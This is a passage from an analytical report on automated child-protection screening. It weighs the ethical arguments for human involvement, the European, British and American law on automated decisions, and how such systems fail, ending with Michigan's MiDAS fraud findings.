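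Adding a person to every case can make it harder to hold the right people to account. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a low-level worker who takes the blame for a system they barely control. Glaberson gives the example of an Uber self-driving car that killed someone. The local prosecutor charged the woman Uber had hired to monitor the car but not the company, although federal investigators found that Uber's oversight had been ineffective.

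Four workshop participants, most of them from child protection, had a similar worry. One caseworker said that if a child died after a worker had disagreed with a score, people would point out that the tool had given a warning. A worker who fears this has a reason to follow a high score even when the facts of the case don't support it. Each decision would then carry a worker's name but involve little of that worker's independent judgment.

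A better principle is that people should answer for what they control. A screener can answer for ignoring something the caller said. A supervisor can answer for accepting a default without reading the report, if there was time to read it. The director has to answer for the cutoff, the choice of model and the number of staff. An agency could fully automate its decisions and still follow this principle if a senior official accepted responsibility in advance and had the power to switch the system off. The principle is a stronger objection to arrangements like the one in which the clerk only presses "approve".

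### Models that learn from public records

Virginia Eubanks argues in the book *Automating Inequality* that these tools oversample the poor, an objection that *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) sets against agencies' hopes for better decisions. The argument runs:

1. Predictive risk models learn from the records of public services.
2. Poor and Black families appear in those records more often than other families whose children are equally safe.
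3. So the scores overstate the danger in their homes compared with other homes.
4. It is unfair to investigate families more often for that reason.
5. So an agency should not act on the scores alone.

The ACLU audit supplies figures on who appears in the records. In Allegheny referrals from 2010 to 2014, these shares of households had at least one member with the record:

| "Ever-in" record | Households with a Black member | Other households |
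|---|---|---|
| Public benefits | 97% | 80% |
| County jail | 65% | 40% |
| Juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |

The county's mental health data includes parents who use public services but not those who pay for private therapy. The auditors compared people whose records differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had a history in the county's behavioral health data. People whose records included that history scored up to three points higher on the 20-point scale.

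None of this proves that the scores overstate the danger. A fact can be more common in one group and still be a real warning sign. In their Allegheny County DHS review, Dare and Gambrill wrote that the racial gaps in the data might not be a cause for concern if they reflected real differences in children's need for protection. But they added in a footnote that the developers' research seemed to show that poverty alone could not explain the gaps. The data can't show whether the gaps reflect real differences in need, because the model predicts removals, which are the agency's own decisions. A director of a private agency, who had been in foster care, told Stapleton and colleagues that six earlier cases meant the system had failed to help six times.

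Dare and Gambrill's second defense was that a biased record does less harm in Allegheny's screening than in policing. When police stop young Black men because police have stopped them before, the result is more stops and more punishment. They argued that a high Allegheny score instead leads to a closer look at the family's real situation and then to help. Glaberson paraphrases this as "we're here to help" and rejects it.

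Parents' accounts also count against this defense. One parent described workers who stripped a child naked and went through the kitchen cabinets. Another called a domestic violence hotline, and the agency investigated her and removed her child. These accounts cannot show how common such treatment is, but they do show that an investigation can hurt a family even if it is meant kindly. Veale, reviewing for the same county, classed investigations as coercive. The defense works better for an offer that a family can decline.

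A stronger objection is that people are biased too, so a model's bias is not in itself an ethical reason to prefer a person who is just as biased. Teachers, police officers and caseworkers produced the records the models learned from, and removing the score would leave their biases in place. Whether staff widen or narrow a model's racial gaps has to be measured.

Fresh information might help more than either. Before the tool existed, Allegheny staff had to make a preliminary visit, called a field screen, whenever a report concerned a child under seven. Dare and Gambrill quote the developers' finding that staff were more inclined to screen out Black children when a visit was required. For older children, whose cases required no visit, staff were more inclined to screen in Black children than white ones. The comparison is between younger and older children, so age may explain part of the difference.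 If the finding is right, the visits protected families by giving staff current information, which a score built from old records cannot provide.

### Who chooses how the model works

The last of the five arguments is about the people who build the model:

1. Building a model involves choices that affect which families the state investigates.
2. Choices of that kind are policy, so someone with public authority should make them openly.
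3. Developers often make them as if they were purely technical.
4. So an agency should not give the resulting scores the final say.

Gerchick and colleagues' main example comes from a footnote about how the Allegheny developers set the threshold for including facts in the model. The developers described their choice as "rather arbitrary" and based on "trial and error". That threshold could have determined whether a parent's psychiatric diagnosis counted toward an investigation.

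The choice of what to show staff mattered even more. The model gives each child a score, but staff see only the highest in the household, or a label based partly on it. The ACLU audit gives the example of a hypothetical family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18 respectively. The call concerns the five-year-old, who has the lowest score, but the software labels the whole family high risk because one child scored 18 and at least one is under 16. The default is then to investigate.

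Under this rule, 33 percent of households with a Black member would have received the high-risk label, compared with 20 percent of other households. Household size did not explain the gap. The county had a reason to consider every child in a referral, since its staff already had to assess them all. But that requirement did not determine which score to show, and the county could have shown all three.

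The auditors also rebuilt the model without the ever-in facts. Its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks children, fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. The ever-in facts added almost nothing to the ranking, yet they marked some parents for life. Among referrals involving five or more people, the model would have recommended investigating 47.4 percent of households with a Black member and 30 percent of others. Removing the ever-in facts narrowed this gap only from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6.

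The audit covered the version in use in July 2021, which the county replaced before the audit came out. The auditors believed several of the same choices still shaped the new version.

Defenders of the tool can answer that human screeners also apply policies nobody approved. One supervisor may treat an old jail record as decisive while another ignores it, and no elected official has voted on either habit. The model's rules are at least on record, so the auditors could remove a group of facts and see what changed, which nobody could do with a supervisor.

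Another problem with the argument is that it supports public control over the design but gives no reason to have a person judge each case afterward. If the problem is a lack of public authority, a legislature could fix it by debating and approving every design choice, including full automation. Some participants in the Stapleton workshops wanted this kind of public control, with stricter rules and a say for families. The researchers suggested a law requiring elected representatives to approve the models.

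Veale proposed that the county pledge to use the Hello Baby score only to offer voluntary support, never to start an investigation. Veale also proposed keeping a second way into the program, based mainly on clinical judgment, for families the data describe poorly, such as those who have just moved to the county. A further suggestion was a legally binding limit on the score's use, which later officials would have to remove openly before expanding that use (Veale, quoted in NCCPR, 2022). NCCPR, a group that campaigns against needless child removals, objects that Hello Baby includes families unless they opt out, which it says fails the conditions set by the county's other ethics reviewer.

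### Can it be wrong to refuse an accurate tool?

Dare and Gambrill's main argument applies to all five. Staff already make these decisions, and some of their mistakes leave children in danger. Every alternative to a model also makes errors, so the ethical question is how the model compares with them. They argued that a more accurate instrument produces fewer false positives and fewer false negatives, so there are "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure". They found it hard to imagine any ethical argument against using it.

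People still make this argument. Allegheny County cites the review on its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page as finding the tool appropriate, particularly because it improved accuracy. In June 2026 the think tank FREOPP argued that earlier reports, police calls and emergency room visits may each look minor but together suggest serious danger. The agency's duty to a child who dies because nobody connected those records is as strong as its duty to a parent who suffers a needless visit.

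Dare and Gambrill are right that a critic has to compare the tool with what staff would do without it. But they made the general claim that predictive models are "more accurate than any alternative" before the county had any results from using its own tool. That accuracy was also measured by how well the models predicted removals. And a better ranking reduces both kinds of mistake only if the agency sets a suitable cutoff.

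The audit also exposes a weakness in the advice to use the most accurate model. Two models with almost the same accuracy can burden different families, and the advice does little to help choose between them. Taken literally, it would favor keeping the ever-in facts because they raise the AUC by 0.002. Someone has to decide whether such a small gain is worth marking a parent for life, since the AUC doesn't measure that harm. Veale accepts that statistical models generally predict better than people, but adds that accuracy is far from the only measure that matters.

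The risk of refusing to use the Allegheny tool is also more limited than it may seem. According to the ACLU audit, the county does not use it for reports of abuse or severe neglect, because state law already requires an investigation of those. Missing a report of other neglect can still do serious harm.

Even if the argument succeeds, it supports people using a tool. The review's approval was conditional on, among other things, training against confirmation bias and enough money for the services families need. Dare and Gambrill wanted experienced professionals to judge how to respond to a high score. The county agreed in its reply, published in the same Allegheny County DHS volume, that a score should "never override the workers' clinical judgment".

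Although the original argument does not go this far, the duty to use the most accurate method would require taking staff out of the decision if software alone made fewer mistakes than staff with software. Someone who wanted to keep them would then need an argument that did not depend on the software's mistakes.

### Which arguments would survive a much better model

A child welfare model could become better at predicting which children will be removed from their homes, or at identifying which children will suffer harm. A perfect predictor of removal would reproduce the agency's past decisions, including their biases. The goal is to identify harm, but no database records enough about it to test properly how well a model does this.

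Suppose a model did identify harm, for every group of families, far better than any team could:

| Argument | What would lose force | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the family's own case | The worry that software misses unusual facts | The view that dignity requires a person's attention |
| Giving reasons | The need to challenge decisions because so many are wrong | The claim that people deserve an explanation and a hearing |
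| Having someone answerable | Some of the urgency, since there would be fewer harms | The need for someone to answer for the harms that still occur |
| Learning from public records | The charge that scores overstate the danger in poor and Black homes | The objection to gathering more data on some families than on others |
| Choosing how the model works | The worry that arbitrary choices make the scores worse | The need for public authority over what counts as harm and when to intervene |

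Greater accuracy would most weaken the argument from public records, because its central claim is that the scores are wrong about particular families. It would affect the argument about design least, because even with a perfect forecast of harm, someone would still have to decide how serious the harm must be before the state enters a home.

Glaberson goes further and argues that, even now, accuracy matters less than the question of when we are comfortable letting a person's past determine their future. This objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate model, but it also applies to a caseworker who relies on a thick case file.

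Most of the remaining arguments in the table do not require a person to judge every case. An elected body could approve the design, a director could answer for the results, and an official could hear complaints. The hotline is a partial exception because the families and children involved can seldom complain in time. Only the appeal to dignity directly requires a person in each decision, and it is also the easiest of the five arguments to reject because many people do not share its view of what respect requires.

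The tools agencies use in 2026 are far from the imagined model. Even at the highest Colorado score, the chance of removal is only about 50%. For now, opponents of full automation can rely on the arguments about error, which are easier to defend.

If automated systems made fewer errors than people, requiring a human decision for the sake of dignity would mean accepting more mistakes. A parent might reasonably prefer a human decision even if it were somewhat more likely to be wrong. But when the mistake is a missed case, the harm falls on the child, who had no say in that preference.

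## What the law forbids, permits and requires

The clearest legal obstacle to automated screening is that a risk score does not measure the legal grounds for investigating a report. Child protection law set those grounds before the software existed.

### Colorado's rules start from the allegation

The Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Making and Screening Reports of Child Abuse and Neglect* (2021), a federal summary of Colorado's rules, dates from the period of the Larimer County trial. Colorado required counties to screen in a report that made a specific allegation of known or suspected abuse or neglect, as state law defines them, gave enough information to find the child, and concerned someone under 18.

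None of the three depends on the family's record. Staff still had to look up earlier referrals within 24 hours and, where appropriate, ask schools, doctors or the police what they knew. That history could help them decide whether the new report amounted to suspected abuse, but it could not replace an allegation.

| | The report makes a qualifying allegation | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score of 20 | Investigate | No ground to investigate |
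| Risk score of 1 | Investigate | No ground to investigate |

The score makes no difference in any of these four cases. It can lawfully affect the decision only when staff are unsure which column applies, for instance because a caller was vague and the family's history makes a harmful explanation more or less likely.

These legal limits are why the Colorado trial had only two groups of families. A third group, in which the score alone decided whom to investigate, would have shown directly what staff add. But the county would have had to ignore some children whose cases the law required it to investigate, and investigate some families without legal grounds. Grimon and Mills describe such a group as legally and practically infeasible.

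Researchers simulated decisions made by score alone. They ranked the children by score and assumed that the county would investigate the top 30 percent, the same share that staff investigated. The simulation does not apply the statutory grounds, so it describes a county operating under a different law. It also turns the score into a recommendation, although the developers designed the score only as a prediction.

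A county could try to get around the mismatch by checking the allegation first and using the score only for unclear reports. In the trial county, state legislation would have been a second obstacle, because it required small teams to make the decisions. Connell's *Statement of Basis and Purpose* later set out a Colorado rule change giving counties more flexibility over when to use this team process, known as RED, so that caseworkers would have more time for families.

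A legislature could make a high score a ground for investigation. Software that compared the caller's account with the legal definitions would also fit the existing grounds better than a score built from old records. The mismatch between the score and the legal grounds is therefore a strong reason not to let this kind of score decide under this kind of law, but not a general reason to keep people in the decision.

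The allegation still governs the case after screening. Under Section 19-3-308 of the Colorado Revised Statutes, the county must tell the alleged perpetrator what the allegation is and give that person a chance to respond. A parent can respond to a specific claim, such as that she left a toddler alone overnight, in a way she can't respond to a screening score of 17. If the family refuses to let the investigator in, a court can order access for good cause. If a parent still refuses, the court can jail that parent until someone produces the child.

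How fast a caseworker must respond also depends on what the caller reported. State rules require a response immediately, within three days or within five days, based on specific and credible information about the child's safety. The law does refer to risk in letting counties offer a voluntary program instead of an investigation, but the low or moderate risk it requires is that of the reported incident, which the Colorado score leaves out.

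### The European right not to face a solely automated decision

European Union law restricts how an authority may reach its decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or EU or national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards. A child protection agency has no contract with the families it screens, and a family that does not know about a report cannot consent, so the agency would need authorization by law. The conditions are stricter if the software uses health records or other specially protected data.

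So Article 22 does not rule out automated screening, because a European country could permit it by passing a law that protects the families' rights and interests. Requiring such a law resembles the ethical argument that someone with public authority should openly choose how a model works. The GDPR's preamble adds that solely automated decisions should not concern a child, but the preamble guides interpretation and is not binding by itself.

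The first question is whether screening affects anyone significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. An investigation very likely does, given the visit, the questions and what may follow. Closing a report changes nothing for the parents, but it may leave a child in danger. The child has rights under Article 22 too, although a small child cannot exercise them.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The main change would make it easier for companies to rely on the exception for contracts, so it would matter little to a child protection agency. Separate amendments that passed in July 2026 changed the AI Act and the regulations on aviation and machinery, but not Article 22.

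#### When the score is itself the decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited when an agency can avoid Article 22 by having a staff member make the final decision (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision.

The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the company that could explain it would have owed the applicant nothing under Article 22.

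Applying the ruling to a hotline takes some care, because SCHUFA was a separate company that sold scores for use in contracts. The ruling fits best where an outside body calculates the score and the agency acts on it. If the agency runs the model itself, the question is whether anyone there made a decision of their own. In both cases, the answer depends on how staff use the score. A team that discusses the allegation and often departs from the score is in a different legal position from one that investigates every family scoring above 15, even if both have the same software and written policy.

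To know which side of the legal line it is on, an agency needs evidence of how its own staff behave. Few agencies have such evidence, but the Colorado trial provided it by hiding some families' scores. It found that staff did not mechanically follow the scores they could see.

#### What a family could ask to have explained

People subject to these automated decisions also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what that requires in February 2025, in case C-203/22. The case arose after an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated check found her credit inadequate.

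The court ruled that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually used to turn her personal data into that result, in a form she could understand. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the outcome might be. A company that claims a trade secret must give the protected material to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

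Publishing the regression weights of a model like Colorado's would therefore not be enough. An agency could comply more easily by telling a father that his household scored 18 and would have scored 15 without a jail record from 2009, so that he knows what counted against him.

Countries may restrict this right by law to protect other people, and such a law could let an agency withhold its explanation until an investigator has seen the child.

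### Whether the AI Act covers child protection screening

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that count. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat that list as exhaustive, and screening reports of child abuse is not on it by name. Three entries come close:

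| Entry in Annex III | What it covers | Does it cover a screening score? |
|---|---|---|
| 5(a) | Deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and services | Probably not |
| 5(d) | Sorting emergency calls and sending first responders | Not for a team that meets the next morning |
| 6(a) | Law enforcement assessing who may become a victim of crime | Only if the police or a similar body use it |

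Entry 5(a) concerns benefits and services that people apply for or receive, such as sickness pay, social housing and childcare. An investigation is not a benefit or service. The draft includes under this entry software that flags benefit claims for a fraud investigation, but only because the flag affects whether the claimant gets the money.

Offers of help are harder to classify. Software that ranks people for scarce home-care hours is high-risk, while software that identifies people in need of preventive care is not, provided nobody uses its output to prioritize or exclude them. A program like Allegheny County's Hello Baby is closer to the preventive-care software if every family can join and the score only prompts an extra phone call, but closer to the home-care software if the county gives its most intensive support only to families with high scores.

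Entry 5(d) would better fit software that monitored live hotline calls and flagged children in immediate danger. The European Commission gives the example of a system that alerts an emergency call-taker to a life-threatening call, and counts it as high-risk even though the call-taker decides what to do.

Entry 6(a) describes almost exactly what these models are for. The draft's main example is software that uses police reports, earlier incidents and social services records to estimate how much danger a victim of domestic violence is in. But the entry applies only to bodies doing law enforcement work, and a child protection agency deciding whether to visit a family is normally doing administrative work. The same model and data could therefore be high-risk when the police use them but unregulated by this part of the Act when the agency does.

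In practice the two bodies overlap. Colorado counties must notify the police immediately when they reasonably believe that abuse has occurred, and must investigate jointly where possible. A European agency that worked this way and shared its scores would struggle to argue that its model had nothing to do with law enforcement.

A score that only a child protection agency uses for screening is probably outside Annex III under the draft guidelines' reasoning. This is odd, because the law covers the sorting of applications for unemployment support. The Commission can add uses to the list, and the guidelines are not final. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026.

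#### A human in the process changes little

If a use is listed as high-risk, an agency cannot exempt its system by adding a person to the process. The European Commission considers only what the system is for, and treats human oversight as a duty that follows from being high-risk. Developers also cannot avoid the classification by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. If one model reads the caller's account, another scores the family, and together they influence the decision, they count as a single system.

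An exemption covers software that does only narrow procedural or preparatory work, but it never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone. Scoring a family from its records is profiling, so the exemption could not cover a risk model.

The draft is more lenient about software that writes summaries. It exempts software that summarizes medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. It also exempts software that summarizes a conversation with an applicant, if the official was present and can check the summary.

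#### What the duties are and when they begin

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), an economic model of liability for failed oversight, summarizes the EU AI Act's two main provisions on human oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

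These requirements overlap with the working test for meaningful involvement, but neither article sets a minimum time for each case, so a screener with the training and the authority could still have only two minutes to review one.

Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to have the organization explain what part a high-risk system listed in Annex III played in a decision that significantly harmed them. Unlike the GDPR right, it applies even when a person made the decision with the system's help. Families do not have this right if screening scores are outside Annex III.

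None of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them. Its preamble cites delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, and the duties will apply to systems listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027.

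According to Modulos, a company that sells compliance software, public authorities may have until 2 August 2030 to bring high-risk systems into compliance if the systems were in use before the new start date. A significant design change would bring a system under the rules sooner. The same regulation softened a general training duty, so organizations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

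### Britain permits more and attaches safeguards

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its general ban with a general permission. Under the new rules, in force since February 2026, an organization may use software alone to make most decisions that significantly affect people, provided it tells them about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

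The old restriction still applies to decisions based on specially protected data, which includes health, ethnicity and religion. To fully automate such a decision, an organization needs explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest. Files on children at risk contain a lot of this data. A British council that wanted software to screen reports using parents' mental health records would therefore gain little from the new freedom, but an office that checks claims by income and address could gain a lot.

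The Act also defines a solely automated decision more explicitly than the GDPR does. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act leaves "meaningful" undefined, but ministers can make regulations about what qualifies.

Most of the detail on what counts as meaningful human involvement has come from the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. Its guidance under the old Article 22 required reviewers to take an active part, not just make a token gesture. They needed the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation, and they had to weigh it alongside other factors. On that reading, a caseworker who starts from a software summary and then studies the evidence is meaningfully involved, but one who, regardless of job title,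 just approves what the summary implies may not be.

At a hotline, these safeguards have the same problem as any appeal, because the family with the right to contest a closed report may never hear about it.

### The United States looks at the procedure and the stakes

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22. The main protection is due process, the constitutional requirement that government follow fair procedures before taking away someone's liberty or property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials cut off a person's welfare payments. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts have decided how much procedure is due by weighing three things:

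- how much the person stands to lose
- the risk of a mistake, and how far a further safeguard would reduce it
- the cost to the government of providing that safeguard

This test does not mention a human decision-maker. A lawyer could use it to demand one, but would have to argue that a human would prevent mistakes.

Parents get the strongest protection at the last stage, when a state seeks to end their rights permanently. Under *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the state must prove its case by clear and convincing evidence. A risk score could not meet that standard alone, because it describes what agencies did in similar cases rather than this parent's conduct.

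The Constitution gives almost no protection to children whose reports an agency closes. Joshua DeShaney was four when his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. Child protection officials in his Wisconsin county had received repeated reports of abuse but left him at home. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the county's failure to protect him from his father did not violate due process. A county that let software close reports would therefore face little constitutional risk from the cases it missed, although it might still be liable under state law. A family it wrongly investigated would have a stronger constitutional claim, even though a missed case can do more damage.

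#### The Loomis ruling

The leading American decision on risk scores is also from Wisconsin. Eric Loomis received six years in prison after pleading guilty to charges related to a drive-by shooting. The judge had mentioned his score on COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because its formula was a trade secret, and that using it meant judging him by the behavior of a group.

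In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the facts behind the score and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it held that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or be the deciding factor in whether the offender can safely stay in the community. It also required reports containing scores to warn judges that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about racial bias.

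*Loomis* supports the claim that a court owes a defendant an individual judgment. It protects that judgment mainly by requiring written warnings, which work only if judges change their reasoning after reading them. The ruling binds only Wisconsin courts. It also concerns sentencing, where the defendant has a lawyer, a hearing and a judge who gives reasons. A family whose report is being screened has none of these, so anyone who cites *Loomis* against automated screening has to explain why its reasoning should apply so much earlier in a case.

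#### Federal rules stop short of the counties

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. The rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, train the people who operate them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal.

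A county child protection agency is not a federal agency, so the memorandum does not govern how it uses a risk score. The rules for any hotline come mainly from the state and the county's own policies. StateScoop reports that the federal Administration for Children and Families is encouraging more states to adopt predictive risk models.

### Do the rules require a person who helps?

All these legal systems let software advise an official, and none bans automated decisions altogether, but they differ on who has to justify what. Under the GDPR, an agency needs specific legal authority to let software decide alone. In Britain, it usually needs only to provide safeguards. An American county has to satisfy state law and, if it takes away someone's liberty or property, show that its procedure was fair. The AI Act regulates how a system is designed and supervised, whether an official or software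 makes the decision, but it probably doesn't cover this use.

They also share a weakness. A legislator can require a person to take part, and a regulator can check that the agency appointed and trained someone, but Bauer points out that these steps are a poor proxy for the ability to catch errors, which an outsider can hardly observe. Studies of automation bias give reason to fear that an agency could meet every formal requirement with staff who almost never notice when the system is wrong.

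One answer is that the law has purposes besides accuracy. A right to put one's case to a person can be worth having even if that person seldom changes the result. This is a fair defense of hearings and appeals, where the family is present. It is a weaker defense of human involvement in a screening decision, which the family never sees and has no chance to speak to. At that stage, the case for involving a person depends largely on whether doing so improves decisions, and the law could reasonably require evidence that it does. Of the rules described here, only the *Mathews* test directly requires courts to consider how much a safeguard would reduce mistakes.

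Rules that apply only to solely automated decisions can reward agencies for adding a token human reviewer. A family has the strongest rights under Article 22 when software decides alone. If a clerk approves each result, the agency can argue that a person decided, so the family has no right to an explanation of the logic or to a fresh human review. The family can cite the SCHUFA ruling or the British requirement of meaningful involvement in response, but it has to show how the clerk actually worked, and the agency holds the records.

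## The safety argument: how automated public decisions fail

The safety argument for keeping a person in screening does not depend on software making more mistakes than staff. Software applies one rule to every case, so a rule that is wrong about one family is wrong about every family with similar data. Staff make mistakes too, but they don't all make the same ones. Software with the same error rate as staff could therefore do more damage, and for longer before anyone noticed.

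### The same error rate with different results

Suppose a county receives reports each year about 1,000 children in real danger. Its staff would miss 100 of them, and a fully automated system would also miss 100.

Each staff team has a one in ten chance of missing any given child, whatever earlier teams decided. The system's mistakes all fall on 100 children whose families have just moved from another state, because the county has no records on them and the system scores an empty record as low risk. Whenever the county misses a child, someone reports that child again, but the new report does not change the system's score.

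| | Staff | System |
|---|---|---|
| Children missed after one report | 100 | 100 |
| Still missed after two reports | 10 | 100 |
| Still missed after three reports | 1 | 100 |
| Chance of missing a newly arrived child at first | 10% | 100% |
| Chance of missing any other child at first | 10% | 0% |

These assumptions probably overstate how well the staff would do. Real teams share training and forms, and a team may trust the judgment of colleagues who closed the last report. If the second team missed half the children the first team had missed, 50 children would still be missed instead of ten. The assumptions also understate how well the software would do, since real models count earlier referrals and a second call would often raise the score. The argument works only to the extent that staff repeat each other's errors less than the software repeats its own.

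Statisticians measure that resemblance with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when they always occur together. If each of n decisions has a probability p of being wrong, the number of errors varies from year to year with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of:

√( n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ] )

For 1,000 children and a 10 percent error rate, the standard deviation of the number of missed children is about 9 when ρ is 0 and about 95 when ρ is 0.1. The average is 100 in both cases, but a county with uncorrelated errors would rarely miss more than 120 children in a year, while one with slightly correlated errors could easily miss 200.

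Once someone finds a repeated error, a single change to the software protects every later child in the same position, whereas no single change would prevent the staff's scattered mistakes. But a repeated error is harder to notice. A supervisor has a reason to ask why when two teams treat similar families differently, but sees no such difference if a system closes every report about newly arrived families.

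### When removal stands in for harm

One source of repeated error is the proxy. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, study models whose recorded target differs systematically from the outcome that experts care about. For a model that predicts removal from home, a simple version of the problem looks like this:

P(removal) = c × P(harm) + f × (1 − P(harm))

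Here c is the share of harmed children officials remove, and f is the share of unharmed children they remove by mistake. In each of two hypothetical groups of families, 10 percent of children suffer harm. Officials watch the first group closely and remove 60 percent of the harmed children and 5 percent of the others. They see less of the second group and remove 30 percent of the harmed children and 1 percent of the others.

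The removal rates are then 10.5 percent in the first group and 3.9 percent in the second. A model that predicted removal perfectly would rate the first group as nearly three times as risky, although the children are in equal danger. An automated system that investigated every family with a predicted risk above 5 percent would visit everyone in the first group and no one in the second.

An analyst who knew c and f for each group could calculate the true 10 percent. The method Guerdan and colleagues developed also relies on such error rates, which a child protection agency would have to estimate.

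### When nobody checks the closed cases

The records also depend on whom earlier staff chose to investigate. Suppose staff receive 1,000 reports, each about one child, from a kind of family they regard as safe, and 100 of the children are in danger. Staff investigate 100 of the reports, chosen roughly at random, and remove the ten endangered children they find. The other 90 endangered children stay where they are. The records then show removals in 1 percent of cases, although 10 percent of the children were in danger.

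A model fitted to these records gives such families low scores. If a fully automated system then closes every report about them, the next year's records show no removals from these families, and retraining the model on those records lowers the scores further. Some of the 90 children would appear in the records again through later reports, but those reports would go to the same system.

Successful help distorts the records in a similar way. If a home visitor makes a dangerous home safe, the agency never removes the child, and the model learns that families like this one are low-risk. An automated system could then withhold the visits that had kept the children safe. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, which prevents the outcome a model is meant to predict. Their method is designed to correct for the effect of treatment, the selection of cases and the faulty proxy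 together, because correcting for only one would leave the others in place.

### When the data leave out what matters today

A risk score built only from old records stays the same when a caller describes a new injury. Adding more of the agency's structured data might not help, because caseworkers often write down things that never reach the forms.

*How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) compared caseworkers' standard risk forms with their written notes for about 2,000 cases in Washington State. In 31.5 percent of the cases where the notes described an unsafe home, the form recorded no risk from it. For medical evidence of sexual abuse, the figure was 25 percent. Either document could be wrong in these cases, or the danger may have changed between the two entries. Still, a model trained on the forms would miss any information that appeared only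 in the notes.

Another weakness of the forms was that a parent's cooperation with the agency was one of the strongest predictors of the overall risk rating. A frightened or angry parent could therefore appear more dangerous on the form, and removing staff from the final decision would still leave their impressions of parents in the data.

Language models can read the notes and the new report, although they may leave out something important when they summarize them.

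### When conditions or data feeds change

When the Colorado trial began, even the newest referrals used to build the model were about six years old. A model's weights stay fixed between updates, but what the facts indicate can change. If a state tightens the rules for a benefit, receiving it becomes a sign of deeper poverty than before. If schools close for months, teachers make fewer reports, and a child's short history with the agency is no longer much evidence that the child is safe.

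A broken data feed can do the same damage overnight. Suppose a family's predicted chance of removal is 30 percent, and that jail and mental health records together add 1.4 to z, the weighted sum in the regression. If the feed fails and the software treats the missing records as "none", the prediction falls to about 10 percent. The scores of all families with those records drop at once, but each new score looks normal. A technical fault has caused Allegheny County's tool to show its staff wrong scores.

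### Michigan's fraud findings

Two benefits systems, neither of which used advanced AI, show what happens when an agency acts on faulty rules at scale. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained how one of them, Michigan's Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), worked and said it was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

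From October 2013, MiDAS looked for discrepancies between what employers and unemployed workers had reported. When it found one, it sent the worker a questionnaire. Workers had 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper, and if they missed the deadline, the software recorded the discrepancy as deliberate fraud. It also recorded fraud when workers chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they indicated that any mistake was unintentional. The software could not assess intent. It then demanded repayment with a penalty, and could later take tax refunds and trigger wage garnishment.

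The agency sent a questionnaire to Patti Jo Cahoo's online account ten months after her benefits had ended. She says she did not see it. The agency treated her lack of response as fraud, demanded $7,095 and added a penalty of $28,380.

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months. Its final review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covered people who had not appealed:

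| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That is about 44,000 reversals in total, and the agency was refunding $20.8 million. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported an earlier figure of 93 percent, which came from a review of only some of the computer's findings.

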